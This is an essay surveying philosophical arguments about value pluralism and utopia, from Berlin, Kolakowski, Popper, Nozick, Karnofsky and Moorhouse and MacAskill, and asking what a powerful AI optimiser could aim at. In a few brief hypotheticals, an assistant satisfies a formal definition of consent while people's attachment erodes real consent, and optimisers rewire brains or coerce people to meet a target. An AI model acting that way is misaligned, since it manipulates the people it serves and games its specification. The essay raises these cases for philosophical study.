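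Arbital adds that we can help people whose preferences run in a circle, like the stamp collector's. If someone's preferences among three pizza toppings ran in a circle, we could still let her choose from all three and make sure that none was poisoned.

This is a convincing reply to the claim that disagreement makes help impossible. But an agreement not to poison people rules out some terrible futures without ranking the good ones, so it isn't enough to build the optimiser. Doing nothing is not always neutral. If people disagree about whether to cut down a forest, an AI that does nothing lets one side win.

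Some defenders of the proposal would be content with any of several good results. If every reasonable way of extrapolating people's wishes led to a world they would love, the AI could pick one of those worlds at random. That seems right if the worlds are good by everyone's standards. Carlsmith's friends are a problem because their ideal world might not be good by Yudkowsky's standards.

Despite his argument, Carlsmith thinks that many humans, given complete power, would produce something far better than a universe of paperclips. He also suspects that much of the danger comes from imagining one agent with complete power. People have never all shared the same values, and they live together partly because laws and institutions stop any one person from imposing their values on everyone else.

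### Several values in one machine

*The Specification Trap* goes further and argues that no fixed description of human values can be enough for a highly capable, autonomous AI. It gives three obstacles, only one of which is that the target does not exist.

The first is that facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose. Someone who picks an answer may be expressing a deep conviction, following the crowd, misunderstanding the question or trying to influence the AI. The recorded choice is the same in every case. There might be a right answer, but this evidence alone would not identify it.

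The second obstacle is plural values. The paper adopts Isaiah Berlin's view that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. On this view, there are no right weights for better research to find.

The third is that an AI's own actions can change what our words mean. Suppose designers tell an assistant to get people's consent before doing anything important, and define consent as explicit approval. If people become attached to the assistant and approve things they would once have refused, it will still meet that definition, but perhaps without the kind of consent the designers cared about.

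The paper argues that the usual remedies interfere with each other. A designer could avoid choosing one value by giving the AI several objectives, but she would then need to know which objectives to include, and she cannot learn this from data about people's choices. The paper does not claim to prove that every possible remedy fails.

It finds the problem of plural values in most current methods. Developers often train language models on ratings from many people and combine the ratings into one score, which settles moral conflicts by how many raters favour each side. Others give a model written principles, such as being helpful and harmless. These principles identify the conflicting values but don't resolve the conflict, so training produces a balance between them that nobody has written down. A third approach makes the AI uncertain about which scoring rule represents a person's values, but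 assumes that some rule does.

The paper objects to incomplete rankings because hidden weights can come back in when the system chooses among undominated options, meaning those that no other option beats. The same objection applies to keeping the values separate, and the town shows what is right about it. Every division that uses all 100 units is undominated, since more healthcare then means less music. If the AI chooses 64 units of healthcare and 36 of music, it acts as if it gave healthcare a weight of 4/7 and music a weight of 3/7. We can work out such weights for every division on the list.

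But the AI may not have used that weight. It could have tossed a coin, or taken the first option that seemed acceptable. A weight we infer from one choice does not commit anyone to the view that healthcare matters more than music.

The objection is stronger when the AI chooses repeatedly. Suppose it gives healthcare 64 units and music 36 this year, then reverses the figures next year. Over two years, each good contributes 8 + 6 = 14. If the AI had divided the resources equally both times, each would have contributed about 14.1. Alternating is therefore worse for both goods, although neither year's choice was a mistake on its own. An agent can avoid such losses by acting as if it always used the same weights. Any constant weights would do, so the argument supports consistency without showing that any one set of weights is correct.

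The paper's criticism that arbitrary choices do not reflect human values seems too harsh if all the remaining options are acceptable. Someone who tosses a coin between a career in law and one in music has not acted against her values. The criticism is fairer when some undominated options are terrible, as they often are. For example, a town with 100 units of music and no healthcare is undominated.

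A designer could exclude the extremes without settling on an exact weight. If she decided that any weight on healthcare between 40 and 60 per cent was reasonable, healthcare would get between 31 and 69 units, and the AI could choose any amount in that range. The limits are a judgement about value, and people might disagree about them, but setting limits requires much less agreement than choosing a single correct number.

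One can also dispute the inference that if values are plural, there are no correct weights for them. Two values can both be basic and still have a correct rate of exchange, and some philosophers deny that any options are incomparable. Even according to the paper, if there are objective moral facts, the task is to estimate them. In that case the target would still exist, though plural values might make it hard to find.

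The paper's own solution is an AI whose values never stop developing through its dealings with people. The paper argues that regular retraining would not be enough, because the AI would still pursue a fixed target between updates. But an AI with developing values will face the same undominated options whenever it acts, as people do, so the argument about choosing from these options cannot show that developing values are better than fixed ones. Their advantage, if anyone can build such an AI, is that it might notice a mistake like forgetting about music. The paper leaves open whether anyone can, and accepts that fixed targets are often adequate for limited tools that people supervise.

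### Should anyone maximise?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that maximising is dangerous unless you are sure you are maximising the right thing. He was writing about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. He thought the movement was about maximising but avoided most of the danger because its members didn't take the idea to extremes. Similarly, a town council that believed only in healthcare might do little harm if its members still went to concerts and didn't want them to end.

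David Manheim disagreed with both halves of this. He pointed out that the philosopher Will MacAskill defines effective altruism as research into how to do the most good with given resources, and the use of the results to try to improve the world. Only the research part mentions maximising, and its idea of the good is tentative. Manheim thought that moderate effort towards a poorly understood goal usually helps a great deal, while further effort achieves less and less and can eventually do harm.

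He also thought the movement had already gone too far. By steering people towards a few supposedly ideal careers, it had left itself short of designers, writers and historians, even for the causes it cared about most. He would have preferred it to treat doing good more like exercise, which benefits millions of people who don't want to become professional athletes.

One reader replied that the best charities may do far more good than good ones, so it is worth searching for the best. Manheim partly agreed. He thought spending 1 per cent of the movement's donations on looking for better causes was obviously sensible and spending 10 per cent was defensible, but spending half was unreasonable.

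Another reader suggested that the two sides were using "maximise" differently. It can mean increasing one measure as far as possible, or it can mean never thinking that you have done enough, so that after saving a hundred lives, saving one more matters just as much. A council could believe it had never done enough for its residents and still check, whenever it gave the hospital more money, what it was taking that money from.

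## The argument that a perfect society is a contradiction

The Oxford historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin thought that a perfect society, in which all good things exist together, is a contradiction. If he was right, no optimiser could build one, whatever its knowledge or power. Drafting the optimiser's target more carefully would not help, as it could if the target had only left something out.

### Three assumptions

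In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, the address that The New York Review of Books printed in 1988, Berlin describes how he came to this view. As a student he read Plato, the Stoics and the philosophers of the Enlightenment, and eventually noticed that they shared three assumptions:

- Every genuine question has one true answer, and all other answers are mistakes.
- There is a dependable way to find the true answers.
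- The true answers are compatible with one another and form a single whole.

Someone could accept all three and still be gloomy about the future. People might be too stupid or too wicked to find out how to live, but the answers would still exist, and perhaps Adam knew them in Paradise or God knows them now. Hegel and Marx thought that ideals changed over history, but they too expected the conflicts to end in harmony.

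Berlin usually called this set of assumptions "monism", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The word can also mean the narrower view that there is only one basic value, but a monist in Berlin's sense can believe in several, provided that they fit together. The Marquis de Condorcet, who discovered the voting paradox, was a monist of this sort. *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1969) quotes Condorcet's claim that nature ties truth, happiness and virtue together with an unbreakable chain.

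One truth cannot contradict another, which is the usual reason for accepting the third assumption, but this does not show that good things can exist together. It may be true that Ana would have a good life as a ship's captain and also that she would have a good life at home with her children. These statements are consistent, though she cannot live both lives at once. In the same way, all the truths about what is good could be consistent even if nobody could have every good thing.

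### From Machiavelli to a contradiction

Berlin began to doubt the third assumption when he read Machiavelli, who wanted to restore something like the Roman Republic. Such a state needs proud, brave citizens who know how to seize power and keep it. Christian morality asks people to be humble and accept suffering, and Machiavelli thought that anyone who lived by it would be trampled. As Berlin reads him, Machiavelli preferred the Roman virtues and thought that nobody could combine them with the Christian ones, but he did not conclude that the Christian virtues were false.

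The Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico gave Berlin a similar example from the history of art. The Homeric Greeks were cruel and oppressed the weak, but they produced the *Iliad*, which a gentler society could not have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some scholars doubt whether Vico really believed that values conflict, since he also professed belief in a divine unity behind them. Berlin's argument can succeed even if he misread Vico. It has three premises:

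1. There are many genuine values, which people can reasonably pursue for their own sake.
2. Some of these values exclude one another, so no society could realise them all in full.
3. A perfect society would realise every genuine value in full.

It follows that no perfect society could exist. Berlin wants the stronger conclusion that we cannot even conceive of one, which requires the second premise to be true as a matter of logic. If values excluded one another only because money was short, we could not afford a perfect society, but we could still describe it. Berlin accepts this requirement, calling the conflict among the "Great Goods" a conceptual truth in the address and writing in the earlier lecture that we necessarily cannot have everything.

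Berlin's claim that a perfect society is a contradiction goes further than his evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that he appeals to ordinary experience, in which people have to choose between ends that matter equally. Experience can show that liberty and equality have conflicted wherever people wanted both, but not that they must conflict. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin sometimes argues more modestly that, without a guarantee that all good things are compatible, experience gives us no reason to think they are. That is a good reason to doubt that a perfect society is possible, but it does not make the idea contradictory.

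Berlin also makes an argument about meaning in the address. If someone tells us that mercy and justice no longer conflict in the perfect world, he replies that the words must then stand for something other than what we call mercy and justice, because the conflict is part of what these values are. This argument is more convincing for some pairs of values than for others.

### Testing the pairs

Justice and mercy are among Berlin's best examples of conflicting values. Suppose Ben has committed a robbery, and strict justice requires him to serve exactly five years. A judge who sentences him to three is merciful, but does less than justice requires. Wiser judges and richer courts would not help, because nobody can impose both sentences. The conflict would disappear if justice set only a maximum and left the judge free to go below it. Some people understand justice this way, but Berlin could fairly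 say that those who believe in strict justice mean something else.

Even strict justice conflicts with mercy only when someone has done wrong, so a society without wrongdoing would have nobody to punish or spare. If mercy is valuable only as a response to guilt, that society doesn't need it, just as a town without fires doesn't need firefighters. But if acts of mercy are valuable in themselves, a perfect society would have to contain forgiven criminals and yet have no crime, which is a contradiction.

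In discussing liberty and equality, Berlin wrote that "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs". This is partly a conflict between one person's liberty and another's. If everyone were free to do anything, including locking other people up, the prisoners would not be free, so total liberty for everyone is contradictory even before we consider equality. But few people want that kind of liberty. Liberals such as John Stuart Mill wanted each person to have an area of life in which others may not interfere, and everyone can have that.

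Liberty of this limited kind can still conflict with equality of wealth. Suppose Ana and Ben both make pots, and customers prefer Ana's. If everyone may buy what they like, Ana will become richer, and somebody will have to tax her or restrict her customers to keep the two incomes equal. But this conflict depends on what people are like. It would not arise if Ana and Ben were equally skilled, or if Ana cared so little for money that she gave the difference away. People may always differ in their talents and desires, but a society in which they did not is conceivable, though it would be strange.

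Other conflicts are over time or money. A great painter may leave his family in poverty while he works on a masterpiece. A generous patron could end their poverty, but the painter would still neglect his children, because he cannot spend time with them while he paints. Nobody can plan a spontaneous act, but a society can plan its railways and let people decide on the day where to go. An optimiser that did most of the planning could leave them even more room for spontaneity.

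The blog post *the incoherent dream of enlightenment* (2019) quotes a passage from Berlin on this point. He thinks that a follower of Vico must see a conceptual clash between what makes Achilles splendid and what people admire in Socrates or the Buddha. One person could hardly have both kinds of greatness, but it is less obvious that one society could not contain both kinds of person. Berlin answers that such qualities belong to whole cultures, and we cannot detach them and combine them. Achilles needs a society that honours warriors above everyone else, and Socrates would be less admirable if he honoured them that way too. But this would not prevent two separate societies from realising one ideal each.

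A fact about how people behave is easily mistaken for a conceptual truth. Sidorsky compares Berlin's argument with one against anarchists, who hope for a society without force. That argument holds that a society without penalties is a contradiction, because every society needs rules and the idea of a rule presupposes a penalty for breaking it. But friends who share a house can have a rule about whose turn it is to cook without threatening each other. Anarchy is unlikely to work because millions of strangers do not behave like good housemates, and that doesn't follow from the meaning of "rule".

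Berlin needs only one pair of logically incompatible values, since a perfect society would have to include everything of value. Justice and mercy may be such a pair, if acts of mercy are valuable in themselves and justice is strict. But a single conflict would be a much smaller obstacle than Berlin's long list suggests. A society whose judges sometimes had to choose between justice and mercy would be imperfect, but it could be wonderful in every other way.

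### Too much salt

One could also reject the third premise. A perfect soup contains the right amount of salt, not as much as possible. A perfect society might likewise contain the right amounts of liberty and equality. That would be a perfect solution in the weaker sense, which conflicts between values do not rule out.

Berlin would deny that liberty is like salt, which a cook has no reason to regret leaving out when more would have spoiled the soup. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he says he would be willing to give up some or all of his freedom to avoid widespread misery, and that he ought to feel guilty if he were never willing to. But he insists that he would still have lost freedom, and that calling the result a higher kind of freedom would only confuse matters. Similarly, a judge who rightly refuses mercy may still have reason to regret it.

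So even the best mixture may involve a real loss. But much of Berlin's practical advice assumes some mixtures are better than others. He recommends trade-offs between values such as liberty and equality, and says the first public duty is to avoid extremes of suffering. He even suspects utilitarian solutions do good more often than not. A government that took this advice could rank many policies, though Berlin thinks its priorities should never be final.

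To deny that there is a best mixture, Berlin needs his further claim that values are incommensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that he might mean only that values have no common measure. Good judgement might then still identify the best mixture in each case. Or he might mean that values are incomparable, so that someone choosing between them can only "plump" for one. This second reading would rule out a best mixture wherever the leading options were incomparable, but it is hard to reconcile with Berlin's confidence that preventing extreme suffering comes first.

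### Abundance, and life after death

An optimiser that ended scarcity could support the painter's family and feed the hungry without taking food from anyone. Berlin replies that every solution creates new needs. Children who grow up with the freedom and comfort their grandparents longed for take them for granted, and face problems that the earlier solutions caused. He calls this a practical obstacle and keeps it separate from the contradiction. The obstacle shows at most that improvement would never end. Each generation could still be better off than the last, and an optimiser could deal with new needs as they arose.

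Some conflicts would also end if everyone came to want the same things. Berlin opens *Two Concepts of Liberty* by observing that when people agree about ends, only questions about means remain, and experts or machines can settle those. The French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon hoped that the administration of things would replace the government of people. An optimiser would be ideal for such a society. But Berlin thinks that people with no disagreements about ends would have lost their moral and artistic imagination, so they would have given up other valuable things for harmony. Agreement about only the most important ends doesn't seem to require this loss, since most people already agree that torture for pleasure is wrong.

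Berlin sometimes limits his claim to life on earth. *The One and the Many*, a First Things review of his collection *The Crooked Timber of Humanity*, quotes him calling the perfect society incoherent "at any rate in terrestrial terms". The reviewer adds that Berlin usually writes as if what is incoherent on earth would be incoherent in heaven too. A real contradiction would be impossible anywhere, so the claim would not need this limit. The limit makes sense if the conflicts depend on features of earthly life, such as limited time and people who do wrong.

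It can also mean that the perfect society is incoherent in the concepts we have on earth. Berlin says that a world in which our values no longer conflicted would be beyond our understanding. A believer can accept this and still hope for such a world, as people who have never heard music could hope for a pleasure they cannot imagine. But this hope cannot guide anyone trying to build a perfect society, because we could not tell an optimiser what to build or recognise the result as what we had asked for.

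### Kolakowski on the end of dissatisfaction

The Polish philosopher Leszek Kolakowski (1982) begins *The Death of Utopia Reconsidered* by describing the place where he would most like to live. It is deep in a mountain forest, by a lake, at the corner of Madison Avenue and the Champs-Élysées, in a small tidy town. He admits that this makes him a utopian, because his dream contradicts itself.

Whether every utopia is a contradiction depends on the definition. Kolakowski defines a utopia as a final condition that people could reach by their own efforts and in which nothing would be left to correct. Its central idea is perfect and everlasting fraternity. This definition excludes plans to improve some side of life and the hope that God will establish paradise. Kolakowski gives several reasons why he thinks a utopia in this sense would defeat itself.

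Kolakowski's first argument concerns needs. He says we can imagine a universal brotherhood of wolves because wolves' needs are limited and could be satisfied. Human needs grow without any limit that we can specify, and free, creative people want things that conflict. They could be completely satisfied only if they stopped developing new wants. Because this is a claim about human nature, an optimiser might get round it by changing people. Kolakowski answers that this would end the human race as we know it.

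Kolakowski also argues that complete satisfaction means stagnation, because progress in science, art and technology is a response to dissatisfaction or suffering. Utopians such as Marx, who promise both satisfaction and progress, are therefore inconsistent. The most consistent utopia he knows is the eighteenth-century monk Dom Deschamps's, in which people are all alike. He remarks that they might as well be stones, which would be just as happy.

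The claim about progress is too general. A pianist who plays well may learn a new piece because she expects to enjoy it, not because she suffers without it. Kolakowski can answer that she still wants something she does not have, so her condition is not final. This is true by his definition, but a final condition in that sense is a much less attractive ideal than the one people usually have in mind. Someone who hoped for a world without misery where people still learned new pieces would not be a utopian in his sense, and he has not shown that such a world is impossible. He mentions that the French socialist Charles Fourier tried to design something similar, with room for competition but not for hostility.

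Kolakowski's remaining reason is that fraternity by coercion is a contradiction. Since people do not become brothers by themselves, utopians try to bring fraternity about through institutions. A state can force Ana to share her bread with Ben, but it can't force her to be his friend. It can stop people from expressing hostility, but must then lie about the hostility that remains. Enforced equality has a similar flaw, because whoever enforces it has more power than everyone else. His example is the Russian revolutionary Pyotr Tkachev, who wanted a revolutionary elite to abolish all elites.

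These contradictions are real, but they come from forcing people to be friends, so they do not rule out a society whose members became friends without being forced. Kolakowski doubts that education would achieve this, because Christians have been trying to teach it for two thousand years with discouraging results. Their record is a reason to expect failure, though an optimiser might teach more effectively than they have.

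He does not want people to abandon the ideal. Opponents of reform have invoked the wickedness of human nature for centuries, and he warns that arguments against utopia can serve as an excuse for any injustice. He concludes that fraternity is indispensable as a guide, even if people don't expect to achieve it, but that it is disastrous as a political programme. In his view, dreams of perfection were harmless literary exercises until people became convinced that they had a technique for realising them.

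### What price would be too high?

Berlin thought that believing in a perfect society was dangerous whether or not such a society was a contradiction. If a society could make everyone happy, just and creative for ever, any sacrifice to achieve it would seem justified. Those who believed they knew the way would also see no reason to let others choose, since they would think anyone who resisted was ignorant or wicked. Lenin and Mao, he writes, believed there was no limit to how many people should be sacrificed for such a society. The Russian radical Alexander Herzen had already objected, after the revolutions of 1848, to sacrificing living people for a distant goal. Berlin adds that the deaths are certain but the goal is never reached.

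The danger of believing in a perfect society does not support the claim that one is inconceivable. A belief can be both dangerous and true, as may be the case with the belief that a certain poison leaves no trace. Another contributor to The New York Review of Books, reviewing *The Crooked Timber of Humanity*, finds the theoretical objection relatively trivial compared with the danger. That may be right about politics, but only the theoretical objection bears on whether a perfect society could exist.

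Berlin's historical claim is also rather sweeping. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* he blames the belief in a final solution, more than any other belief, for the slaughter of individuals for the sake of great ideals. That belief clearly played a part in some of the worst crimes of the twentieth century. But rejecting a single ideal for all humanity does not make people peaceful, because someone who believes there are many genuine values can still choose one and sacrifice everybody to it. The same reviewer argues that the German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder, whom Berlin admired for holding that each people has its own values, helped to found a cult of the nation that ended in Nazism.

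### Popper's alternative

The philosopher Karl Popper drew a practical distinction between two kinds of social engineer in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). A utopian engineer decides what the ideal society would be like, then rebuilds the whole of society to match. A piecemeal engineer looks for the most urgent evils and tries to remedy them one at a time, for instance by introducing unemployment insurance.

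Popper's case for piecemeal reform is mostly that it lets governments learn from their mistakes. If a government introduces unemployment insurance and poverty rises, it has a fair chance of finding out why, and it can change the scheme. If it transforms farming, schools, courts and industry in the same year, nobody can tell which change caused which result. Rebuilding everything also requires a few people to have great power, and they will tend to suppress complaints and so not hear which measures are hurting people. The work may take longer than a lifetime, and if their successors have a different ideal, the first generation will have suffered for nothing.

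Popper also thought people agree more easily about evils than about ideals. Supporters of rival religions may both want to end a famine, though they could never agree on a perfect society. Since he believed no scientific method could settle disputes over ultimate ends, he expected utopians with different blueprints to end up fighting.

Small steps are not always safe. In 1967 Sweden had to switch the whole country from driving on the left to driving on the right at once, because a gradual change would have killed people. But this reform had one clear purpose, and other countries had already shown what driving on the right was like. Popper objects to changing so much that nobody can learn from the results. An optimiser that could predict those results would avoid part of this objection, but it would still need people to be free to tell it what they found unbearable.

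### A cautious monist

Someone could accept all three of the assumptions that Berlin attacked without thinking that she has found the answers. She could believe that there is one best way to organise society, and test small reforms because she may be wrong about what it is. Popper allows for this position, since he says that a piecemeal engineer may hope that humanity will one day reach an ideal state. The review in First Things distinguishes hoping for perfection from craving a guarantee of it, and suggests that people can hope for it without pursuing it through politics. Berlin's own wording also allows for her position. He writes that a single standard is bound to meet some human development that it does not fit, and will then serve to justify cruelty, "provided it is inflexible enough".

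But being unsure is not enough to make her safe. Suppose she thinks that a perfect society would do as much good as saving ten billion lives, and that killing a thousand people would increase its probability by one in a million. The expected benefit is ten thousand lives, so if she cares only about expected benefits, she will kill the thousand people, even though she is almost certain that the killing will achieve nothing.

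A monist can avoid this conclusion in two ways. She can doubt that the killing would make a perfect society more likely, since violence on behalf of ideals has so often made things worse. Or she can hold that one of the true answers is a rule against killing innocent people, even for a very large benefit. Monists believe that questions of value have true answers which fit together, and they can believe this without being committed to maximising.

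Someone who holds back only because of doubt will hold back less as her evidence improves. An optimiser that could reliably predict the effects of its actions might have little doubt left, and so no reason to hold back. Berlin has a further reason to resist such an optimiser. If several ways of life are equally worth choosing, someone who forces people into one of them cannot claim that it was the right answer, however much she knows.

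## Societies of many kinds and improvement without an ideal

If several ways of life are equally worth choosing, someone who builds a society for only one of them fails the people who would have chosen another. Nozick thought that almost every utopia in literature had this fault. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he listed more than thirty people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Picasso, Gandhi, Henry Ford and the reader's own parents, and said he thought no one kind of life would be best for all of them. He proposed a utopia of many communities, which people could found, join and leave as they liked. An optimiser that accepted this proposal would only have to maintain the conditions in which people could look for a society that suited them, and could do so without knowing which society is best.

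### Worlds that nobody wants to leave

Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which you could create any world, along with its inhabitants, by imagining it. The inhabitants would have the same power, so anyone who wanted to leave could imagine another world and move there. If Ana imagined a world where everyone worked for her, the others would imagine the same world without Ana and leave for it. She could not prevent this by imagining people who love working for her, because Nozick does not let anyone specify what the inhabitants will want.

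In Bader's reconstruction, a world is a utopia if and only if it is stable, meaning that none of its inhabitants can imagine another world that they would rather live in and believe would be stable. Ana might prefer a world where everyone works for her, but she knows that the others would leave it, so her preference does not make her present world unstable.

The test is easy to pass in some ways. People judge their world by their own standards, and they judge only its institutions, so a utopia could still have terrible weather and a lot of unrequited love. Its institutions can also change over time, since people whose preferences change may need different ones.

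In the real world, communities take the place of imagined worlds. Nozick's framework for them is a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does nothing else. Some people could found a monastery and others a commune, with rules as strict as the members would accept.

Bader's most promising argument for this framework is that it is compatible with every community anyone might consider ideal. If a government did more than a minimal state does, for instance by banning communal ownership, people who wanted to own everything in common could not live in the community they thought best. If nobody wanted to, the ban would have no effect. So if everyone lived in the community they thought best, no government would in practice be doing more than a minimal state. But this argument sets only an upper limit on government, so it gives no reason to prefer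 a minimal state to a smaller one or to none.

### Leaving, growing up and sharing the land

Unlike someone moving between imagined worlds, a person who leaves a real community can lose her home, her job and her friends. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that men whom a Hutterite colony had expelled for changing their religion had no right to a share of its property, although they had worked there for years. Someone who expects to leave with nothing may stay in a community she dislikes, so a real community's stability does not show that its members think it best.

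Bader answers by asking whether people would stay if leaving were free and nobody forced them. This repairs the definition but weakens the case for a minimal state, because a government that helped with the cost of moving might get more people into communities they preferred. People can also get stuck because nobody wants to be the first to move to a new village, or because they wrongly believe that it would not last. Bader thinks it is an empirical question what size of state would deal with these problems best. An optimiser could make houses and transport cheap, but leaving would still involve some losses, such as Ana having to leave her mother if her mother will not come with her.

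Children do not choose the community they grow up in. Nozick admitted that they raise harder problems than adults do, because somebody has to make sure they know about the alternatives, and their parents' community may not want them to know. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. A child who leaves school at that age may later be free to leave the Amish, but she will be less prepared for life elsewhere.

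More extreme cases show that stability is not enough. A community that brainwashed its children into wanting no other life would pass the test, because the test takes people's preferences as they are. Bader points out that a community could also become stable by killing everyone who wanted to leave, since only the living have preferences to satisfy. An optimiser told to "make every community stable" could use either method, like the genie that rewired people's brains. Nozick's theory of individual rights forbids both, but he meant his argument about utopia to convince people who reject that theory.

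The framework also does not settle how resources should be divided. A minimal state has to stop one community from seizing another's assets, but as Bader notes, the argument about utopia does not determine whose assets they are. If one man owns all the land in a valley, his neighbours can form only communities that need no land. Nozick again relies on his theory of rights, according to which people own what they acquired justly or received from someone entitled to it. A critic who thinks everyone has a claim to an equal share of the land could accept his idea of many communities but redistribute the land first.

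Some communities also want to control others. Nozick distinguishes missionaries, who want to convert everyone but only by persuasion, from imperialists, who would use force. Under the framework, imperialists may live by their own principles but may not impose them on their neighbours. Bader argues that this restriction, though it looks biased against imperialists, follows from the idea of a society that is best for each of its members, without any further moral premise. Only people's preferences about their own community count, because a society could in principle satisfy all of these, but it could not satisfy everyone's preferences about how other people live, as in the case of Prude and Lewd.

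However, even those preferences can conflict. In the thought experiment, Ana can always imagine another doctor for her village, but in reality there may be only one. Bader considers a community that cannot survive without a particular member, who would rather live elsewhere. If fifty villagers would lose the community they love when their doctor left, a government trying to maximise the number of people living in their ideal community would force her to stay. The framework protects the doctor only if it limits what anyone may do to her, rather than setting a goal to maximise. The villagers then lose their community, so even a framework for many utopias is not a perfect solution in the strict sense.

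### Why descriptions of utopia put people off

Nozick says little about daily life in his communities, which may be an advantage. Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, argues that detailed utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because much of what people enjoy, from jokes to friendships, depends on challenge or conflict. They sound homogeneous because a writer who describes one way of life in detail seems to be prescribing it for everyone. They sound alien because people in a very different world would miss many things about their present lives that they could not easily list.

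One of Karnofsky's examples is *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a planned community. Its members work about four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, sport and study. That sounds pleasant, but they also raise children communally and have a taboo against thanking one another. Karnofsky pictures fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain.

Karnofsky also surveyed several hundred people, recruited through the online service Positly, who overwhelmingly identified with the political left. They rated descriptions of utopias, some taken from existing writings and others he had made up, on a five-point scale. None averaged as high as 4. The best-rated utopia resembled Nozick's framework, since people in it could do whatever they liked as long as they did not interfere with anyone else. Karnofsky had not expected it to come first, given the respondents'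 politics. A utopia he had written around government did very badly.

*What if AI development goes well*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the poll as evidence that utopias are unpopular if they do not respect pluralism, meaning people's different ideas of a good life. But the winning description also promised that everyone would have strong friendships, feel happy and be able to afford whatever they wanted, so we cannot tell how much of its rating was due to freedom. The sample was also too skewed to be a good guide to what people in general want.

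Single improvements were much more popular than whole societies. Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia* reports ratings of 4.5 or higher for a world where no one goes hungry, one without violent conflict and one without discrimination by race or gender. One explanation is that a full description gives people more to dislike. If 90 per cent of people like each of five features, and their tastes for different features are unrelated, only about 59 per cent will like all five.

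Karnofsky arranges possible utopias on a scale from conservative to radical. The most conservative is today's world without cancer, which is clearly an improvement but far from perfect. The most radical is intense pleasure for everyone all the time, which many people find horrifying. In between, he imagines a world where nobody has to work for food or medical care, and people compete to make far more ambitious art, games and science. He deliberately keeps jealousy and disappointment in it.

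Karnofsky's last example is a waiting room with a door to each of these worlds. People choose a door, can arrange to come back and choose again, and can add worlds of their own. This is close to Nozick's thought experiment, and Karnofsky finds it more satisfying than any of the individual worlds.

He concludes that utopias are hard to describe, not that they are impossible. Someone from three hundred years ago might be horrified by much of modern life, yet might have accepted the changes if they had come one at a time. Our dislike of a utopia on paper is therefore only weak evidence that people would be unhappy there, though a reader who objects to communal child-rearing in *Walden Two* may have noticed a real loss.

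### A wonderful future that falls far short

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that a world in which people are free, rich and content may still have lost most of the value it could have had. They use "eutopia" to mean a future nearly as good as any we could reach.

They measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles. Human extinction counts as 0, and a best feasible future, one at least as good as 99.99 per cent of the ways things might go, counts as 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with equal chances of extinction and a best feasible future. They call a future mostly great if it is worth at least 0.5, and a eutopia if it is worth at least 0.9.

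Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. They can choose among many cultures, science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. Anyone who denies that this future is mostly great must think it is worse than a coin toss between a best feasible future and the end of humanity. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that it is not intuitively obvious that the utopia is worse than the coin toss, but they think most plausible moral views imply it.

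Their first argument is that a single mistake could prevent most of the value the future might have had, even if nobody at the time noticed it. Suppose future people create vast numbers of conscious digital beings and own them as we own software. If these beings matter morally, their lives may be much worse than they could have been. But if they get the vote, they may soon outvote humans, which would be a disaster if human values are distinctively important. Or people might fill the galaxy with blissful machines, like the genie told to maximise pleasure, and lose almost everything of value if knowledge and friendship matter for their own sake.

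Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, while one better than 99.9 per cent of them is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures are at least half as good as that.

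This result depends on multiplying the factors. If we average the same five factors instead, about 69 per cent of futures are at least half as good as one that is better than 99.9 per cent of the others. Multiplication is plausible for consciousness but less so for diversity, because a world of happy, free people who are all rather alike seems to have lost some of its value, but not almost all of it.

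Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument starts from moral views on which doubling the number of flourishing lives always doubles the value. They say humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future. To come close to that future, people would also have to put almost all the resources of those galaxies to very nearly the best use, because the best uses may be far better than the rest.

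Other views set an upper limit on value. If the limit applies to the whole universe, it makes little difference in practice. The universe is probably so large that humanity can change its total value only slightly, and over such a small range value rises almost in proportion to the good things added. If the limit instead applies only to what humanity adds, and is low enough for us to approach, more good things would soon add little value. But if bad things are totalled separately, a single star system's worth of them could remove more than half the available value, even in a civilisation that filled the reachable universe with good things.

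Moorhouse and MacAskill find only one kind of view easy to satisfy. It subtracts the bad things from the good ones, then caps the result at a low level. They doubt this view too, because it implies that if a million galaxies of bad things exactly cancelled a million galaxies of good ones, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

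A critic could start with the views that place no upper limit on value. On these views, a one-in-100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this can seem fanatical, and some people will reject these views because of it.

Someone who is unsure which view is right could average their scores. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, the common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on a view without an upper limit and 0.8 on each of two views with one. If all three views are equally likely, the average is about 0.53, which makes the common-sense utopia mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that averaging this way means arbitrarily assuming that the gap between extinction and a best feasible future matters equally on every view. They think more plausible methods give the unlimited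 view more influence, but they do not argue for any strong conclusion about how to compare the views.

The measure also requires a complete ranking, as they acknowledge. If two futures can be incomparable, as some philosophers think careers in law and music are, there may be no gamble exactly as good as the common-sense utopia, in which case the measure can't assign a number to its value.

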